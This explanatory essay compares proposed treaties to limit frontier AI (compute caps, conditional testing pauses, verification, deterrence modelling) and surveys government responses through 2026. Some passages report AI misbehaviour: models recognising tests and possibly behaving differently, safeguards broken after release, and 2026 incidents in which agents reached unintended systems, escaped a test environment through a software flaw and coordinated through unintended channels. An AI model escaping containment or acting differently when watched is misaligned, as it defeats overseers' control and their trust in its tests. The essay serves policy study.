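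Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may not be dangerous in practice. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would therefore run more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial takes time and covers only one danger. The British institute has said that tests cannot certify a model as safe. Even small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results.

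A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, although the result does not show that the model behaved better during tests. Newer models are probably better at distinguishing tests from real use.

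The conditional treaty would give public testers access to a model's inner workings. This would help because researchers can look there for signs that a model has recognised a test, but they cannot yet read its reasoning reliably. Testing during training also helps, since it may reveal a dangerous ability before the model is complete. Scher and colleagues still consider it too risky to wait for such a warning. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

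The alternative is for developers to prove that their models are safe. The Observatory's *Time* article would let a company continue if it could show that its model's risk of loss of control was below a threshold such as 0.002% a year, which it gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal for damage to a reactor core that is five times as high, at 0.01%. Even at the stricter figure, if a hundred models each carried an independent risk, the chance of at least one loss of control over 50 years would be about 10%. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no comparable method exists for AI.

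If the institutes required proof of safety, they could not approve any model above the threshold, and the conditional treaty would become a halt. If they waited for proof of danger before blocking a model, the treaty would amount to little more than mandatory testing. Much of the treaty's political appeal comes from leaving the standard of proof open. MIRI's agreement also uses tests to decide whether to adjust its limits or stop a monitored run, but its ban stays in place when evidence is lacking. This rule is safer if the danger is real, but it would also block many harmless models.

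### Whether anyone would catch a cheat

Both proposals rely on monitoring chips. Scholefield and colleagues would use customs and financial records, satellite images, power consumption and inspections. They consider tracking devices built into chips the least feasible method for now. Scher and colleagues add cameras and resident inspectors, and would rerun some declared jobs to check that their owners described them truthfully. They also suggest keeping connections between chips fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train a large one. They think secure monitoring devices inside chips would take another two to five years to develop.

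Larger sites are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A thousand H100s can reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so a site that might go undetected could break the agreement's central rule. Sixteen H100s would need about two years, even at an optimistic speed. The limit on small clusters is therefore sensible, but governments may be unable to enforce it without informants, to whom the agreement offers asylum.

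The United States and China could also each veto short-notice inspections on their own territory. Parties can request a visit to a suspected site, and the host must open it within 24 hours, but the Executive Council must first agree unanimously. Scher and colleagues would have both countries continue their own intelligence work, and a veto would itself arouse suspicion. But suspicion is much less useful than an inspection to a government deciding whether to resume a race.

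Detection also has to come in time. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the second source dries up as the gap closes. With constant research speeds, the time the follower needs to catch up is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

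where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month. In Gan's main example, borrowing supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

During a pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips to close the same visible gap, and catches up sooner. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of honest pausing and to 5.7 months after two years.

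Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from an honest pause and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. Countries no longer gain by cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. Reaching that chance takes more monitoring when there is less time to discover the cheating. If the time is short enough, the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from pausing instead of racing.

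| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the countries never agree. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, the pause lasts 25.5 months. The catch-up time is shorter when the rivals are more equal. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the standard monitoring cost.

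Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and they largely determine the dates, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive win, although in the main example the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced AI first. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. It implies that the catch-up time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. MIRI's agreement lets the Executive Council limit chip production and bans research on more efficient chips, so the catch-up time would shrink considerably more slowly. The conditional treaty has no such limit, so chips would keep accumulating before and during a pause.

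Deterrence in Gan's model also leaves a cheating country with a 68% chance of success, which is poor protection if one success could be fatal. Cutting the chance to 5% at the start of the pause would require monitoring that costs more than four times what either country gains. MIRI replies that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, so a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, but this helps only if both governments believe it.

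### When a halt should end

The conditional treaty pauses one model at a time, and each pause presumably ends when the institutes are satisfied. A general halt needs a rule for ending, and arms control offers little guidance. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the main nuclear, biological and environmental agreements and found none that specifies what achievement would end it. Most only include terms for a country to leave early.

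Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting MIRI's halt. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving AI control problems, and would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong protection against misuse and a single, cautious AI project under global monitoring. These conditions address the right dangers, but governments could argue indefinitely about whether they had met them. Finke notes that requiring a global project would also let a country whose participation is essential prolong the halt by staying out.

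Simpler conditions are easier to check but are weaker evidence of safety. Everyone can tell when a fixed term has ended, but companies may spend its last year preparing to race. A period without serious AI accidents would show only that the permitted systems were safe, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident. Technical tests can also mislead. Finke describes a system that no one could get to give harmful answers in all ten test cases, despite about 3,000 hours of attempts. After its developers opened it to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

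Finke recommends five years of restrictions, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. The countries would then have to agree on those conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the restrictions by two years or let them end. The plan resembles the two-step ozone treaties, except that the limits on AI would apply from the start. It also avoids defining safety now, when nobody knows how to define it.

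A fixed term also favours whoever wants to resume, because under Finke's plan a country could end the restrictions by refusing an extension. MIRI's agreement has no end date, and changing it requires both the United States and China to consent, so either one could prolong the halt long after the danger had passed. The choice again depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who thinks a mistaken restart could be fatal will prefer MIRI's rule, while governments may be more willing to sign something that expires. Five years is also far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, so a term that long would need cheap monitoring or a limit on new chips.

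The two plans differ even more on leaving early. Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because a company has built a large AI data centre in about that time, and members must be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Without such an outsider, Finke would allow no withdrawal. MIRI's agreement requires twelve months' notice, and the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that has decided to race is unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but they left it out of their draft.

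## Comparison with the Convention, and how governments responded

| Treaty | Harm addressed | What triggers a duty | Military AI | Who checks compliance | Which states must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Convention | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Use of AI by public bodies, and by companies on terms each state chooses | Excluded | National bodies; states also report to each other | Any five signatories, at least three from the Council of Europe |
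| TAISC | Loss of control | Training above 10²³ FLOP | Limits apply to every developer | A compliance commission | Intended to be global |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI | Loss of control and human extinction | Safeguards from 10²¹ FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Covered | The parties, later an agency | Any two |
| Conditional treaty | Loss of control, other malfunctions, malicious use | A failed test of a model above a threshold still to be set | Covered | AI safety institutes | At least the United States and China |
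| MIRI agreement | Premature superintelligence | Monitoring from 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴; any cluster of more than 16 H100s | Same limits apply | Resident inspectors and national intelligence services | The United States and China first, then all states |

The Convention protects people from AI that is already in use. It lets a person who is refused welfare contest the decision, whereas none of the four drafts gives individuals any rights, and a benefits system trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would fall below every numerical threshold in the table. The drafts would require training limits, chip counts and inspections, none of which the Convention requires. The Council of Europe calls its treaty "essentially technology-neutral" and says this will help it last, while a FLOP limit starts to become outdated as soon as it is set. A state could join both the Convention and a compute treaty without contradiction,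 but there is a risk that joining one will be mistaken for joining the other. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*, for example, described the Convention as an "AI safety treaty".

No government appears to have responded to any of the four drafts by name, though a minister may have done so in a letter or parliamentary answer that attracted no notice. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked the institute for concrete proposals. Governments have, however, taken positions on the ideas in the drafts, including some outright refusals.

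### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The governments at Bletchley made no binding commitments and did not set up the working group that Bilge's open letter had requested a few days earlier. In their declaration, they agreed that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together and meet again. They also commissioned a scientific report, with Bengio as chair. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading companies that public bodies would help test new models.

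The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, explained his reluctance a week before the summit. He took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously, but asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The Existential Risk Observatory's later proposal is one answer, since states would write the rule in advance and stop training only when tests justified it. But they would still have to decide what counts as dangerous, which requires the knowledge Sunak thought was missing. Miotti and Wasil instead wanted developers to wait because AI was not yet well understood. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, still argues against "waiting for another warning shot".

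The United States briefly had its own compute threshold. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which Miotti's treaty would ban them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to a conditional pause, but left companies to decide when to pause. Sixteen AI firms promised to set thresholds for acceptable risk, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them, so the promise had the same weakness as the scaling policies that Miotti and Wasil had criticised. Governments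 agreed to work on shared thresholds before the next summit, but did not turn them into limits.

At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which set no limit on training. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

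The drafters reply to Vance's worry about innovation that they would leave most AI alone. Under MIRI's agreement companies could keep running existing models, and the conditional treaty would not stop anything until a model failed its tests. This reply works well for a hospital that uses a small diagnostic system but poorly for a company whose next product needs a larger model. Scher and colleagues accept that their halt would sacrifice useful technology.

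### The United Nations, China and the European Union

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where states would discuss rules. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* that the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can bind a state, and their mandate excludes military AI. Treaty drafters could still use the panel, since a conditional pause needs assessments that both the United States and China might trust.

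The following month, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He defended national sovereignty and dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the scientific panel's 40 members, which suggests it was also unlikely to accept foreign inspectors.

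The proposals make some allowance for sovereignty. Under the conditional treaty, each country's own institute would order its tests, and MIRI would give the United States and China a veto over most decisions. These arrangements protect those two countries much better than any others. A smaller country outside MIRI's agreement would have no veto, and the parties could bomb its data centre. The sovereignty objection to MIRI's agreement is therefore weaker when the United States raises it than it would be if a country such as Brazil did.

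China has been much more supportive of international institutions, but has not proposed a compute cap. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported a role for the UN, human control over AI, and tests based on levels of risk. It also insisted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai, to spread access to AI and coordinate rules. TAISC's promise of shared access to safe models fits this policy fairly well. But Miotti's plan to deny advanced chips to states outside a treaty looks to Beijing rather like the American export controls China already faces.

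The European Union's AI Act includes a compute threshold, but crossing it triggers duties rather than a ban. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. PauseAI's proposed halt starts at the same threshold, while the bans in Miotti's treaty and MIRI's agreement start at a tenth of it. The Act shows that governments can write a compute threshold into law, but it is little evidence that they would accept a cap.

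### From compute limits to a ban on superintelligence

In autumn 2025, campaigners shifted towards shorter demands that more people could sign. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN that September, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that they would never permit. More than 200 prominent people backed it. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

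Neither text contains a FLOP figure. This avoids the dispute over how much compute is dangerous and partly explains the broad support, since someone can oppose superintelligence without having a view on whether 10²⁴ FLOP is too much. But a ban on superintelligence is harder to verify than a compute limit, because inspectors can count chips but have no reliable test for whether a partly trained model will become superintelligent. A government that signed such a ban would soon need technical rules like those in the drafts.

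The demand reached legislatures in 2026. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. ControlAI, the organisation Miotti leads, published their letter. Miotti had therefore helped win substantial support for the idea of a treaty, though the letter as Stan describes it did not ask for his text. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

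In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The permanent ban goes further than MIRI's proposed halt, which would be lifted if researchers solved the control problem. An American law would bind most of the leading companies, though MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months.

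### The incidents of 2026

Several accidents gave these campaigns a larger audience. In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, described them to parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). During tests and development work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, AI agents had gained access to real systems that their operators had not meant them to reach. One agent exploited an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through unintended channels.

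Narayan said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If so, the incidents are a better argument for enforcing ordinary precautions than for halting development. But he also accepted that stronger models would need stronger controls, and that capabilities might advance faster than the means to secure them. The companies and the institute that failed to take ordinary precautions are among the world's most experienced at testing AI, so it is harder to assume that others will take them.

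He called the risks transnational and promised closer work with foreign institutes and security agencies, but did not propose a treaty. Three weeks later, Lord Goldsmith asked in a written House of Lords question what the government was discussing with other countries about regulating superintelligence (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office that Britain regulates most AI at the point of use and that its institute shares information with others. He neither accepted nor rejected a treaty. The compute drafts would regulate a model earlier, before it could be used.

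Other governments went further on 21 September, when 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), led by Finland and Norway. They wanted mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents, and they asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among the signatories, but the United States, China and the United Kingdom were not on the first list.

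This is the closest a sizeable group of governments has come to the conditional treaty. A dangerous ability would trigger an international response, and outsiders would check what was happening. However, the institution would only convene states, and the leaders did not say that anyone would have to stop training. They committed to exploring the idea, and the two countries whose consent the conditional treaty most needs were not among them.

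At the General Assembly the same week, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Guterres also asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, which he compared, as 정 reported, to how rival powers managed a shared danger during the Cold War. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, instead suggested that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so that nobody would depend on the United States or China. Bilge's letter had also proposed pooling resources, but for safety research under a cap. An open frontier model would add another competitor, and anyone could copy it.

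Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but found them too vague. He wanted every country to license AI systems before development as well as before release, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that broke basic safety rules from its market. Any large economy could start much of this without waiting for a treaty.

In November, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised a common way to evaluate advanced models for risks including loss of control, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. This would help with a practical problem in the conditional treaty, since institutes cannot easily accept each other's conclusions while they test in different ways.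 The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and the commitments do not limit training.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution and that the Justice Department would watch the technology. He also likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). This rejection covers all four drafts.

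The argument about protecting industry came at an odd moment, because several American AI executives had recently called for a coordinated slowdown. The day after Trump spoke, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Companies may have selfish reasons to want rules, such as keeping out smaller rivals, but the executives' request undercuts the claim that only outsiders want to regulate AI companies.

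Days later Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, noted that experts considered such steps important even though the summit produced no major breakthrough. The dialogue was due to meet in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump had decided to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is little guide to the agenda.

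The agreement shows that Trump's objection to global schemes does not rule out a bilateral arrangement. It also resembles the opening steps in MIRI's illustrative path, where the two countries set up secure channels before they negotiate any limits. Miotti's treaty also included a hotline. But a channel for incidents can be useful without leading to anything more, and neither side announced talks on limiting training.

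Xinhua reported that Trump had also told the General Assembly that the United States would keep its lead in AI. Competition with China is a serious objection to limits that the United States would adopt alone, and MIRI's six-month estimate supports it, but it is a much weaker objection to a treaty that holds China to the same limits. The drafters reply that a common cap preserves the two countries' relative positions, provided that the United States could detect Chinese cheating in time. Wanting to stay ahead is therefore a better reason to bargain hard over inspections than to refuse to negotiate.

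### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By late 2026 it had still not introduced the law, and Parliament was becoming impatient. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory access to models, controls on training and a "power to stop". A government without such powers could sign a conditional treaty but would have trouble carrying it out. The Commons was due to hold its first chamber debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. Ben Lake, the Welsh MP leading the debate, wanted binding rules at home and British leadership abroad (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

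Burnham's position changed markedly at the end of the month. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute had written to him that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, although the institute remained highly uncertain. Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the institute had also found no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. Campaigners had based their case for a cap on much the same judgement in 2023.

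Burnham drew a milder conclusion from it. He proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Independent experts might do the checks inside the companies' laboratories, which would give them better access than most public testers have had. States would still need a way to check each other, though. Burnham set no limit on training, and told the committee that the principles were the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", a term he borrowed from Trump.

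Burnham hopes to turn them into an agreement when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. In September he had presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The G20 has a clear advantage over the Council of Europe because both the United States and China are members. But it usually works by consensus, so the United States could limit any text to what Trump will accept. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so an American refusal could also delay Britain's own rules.
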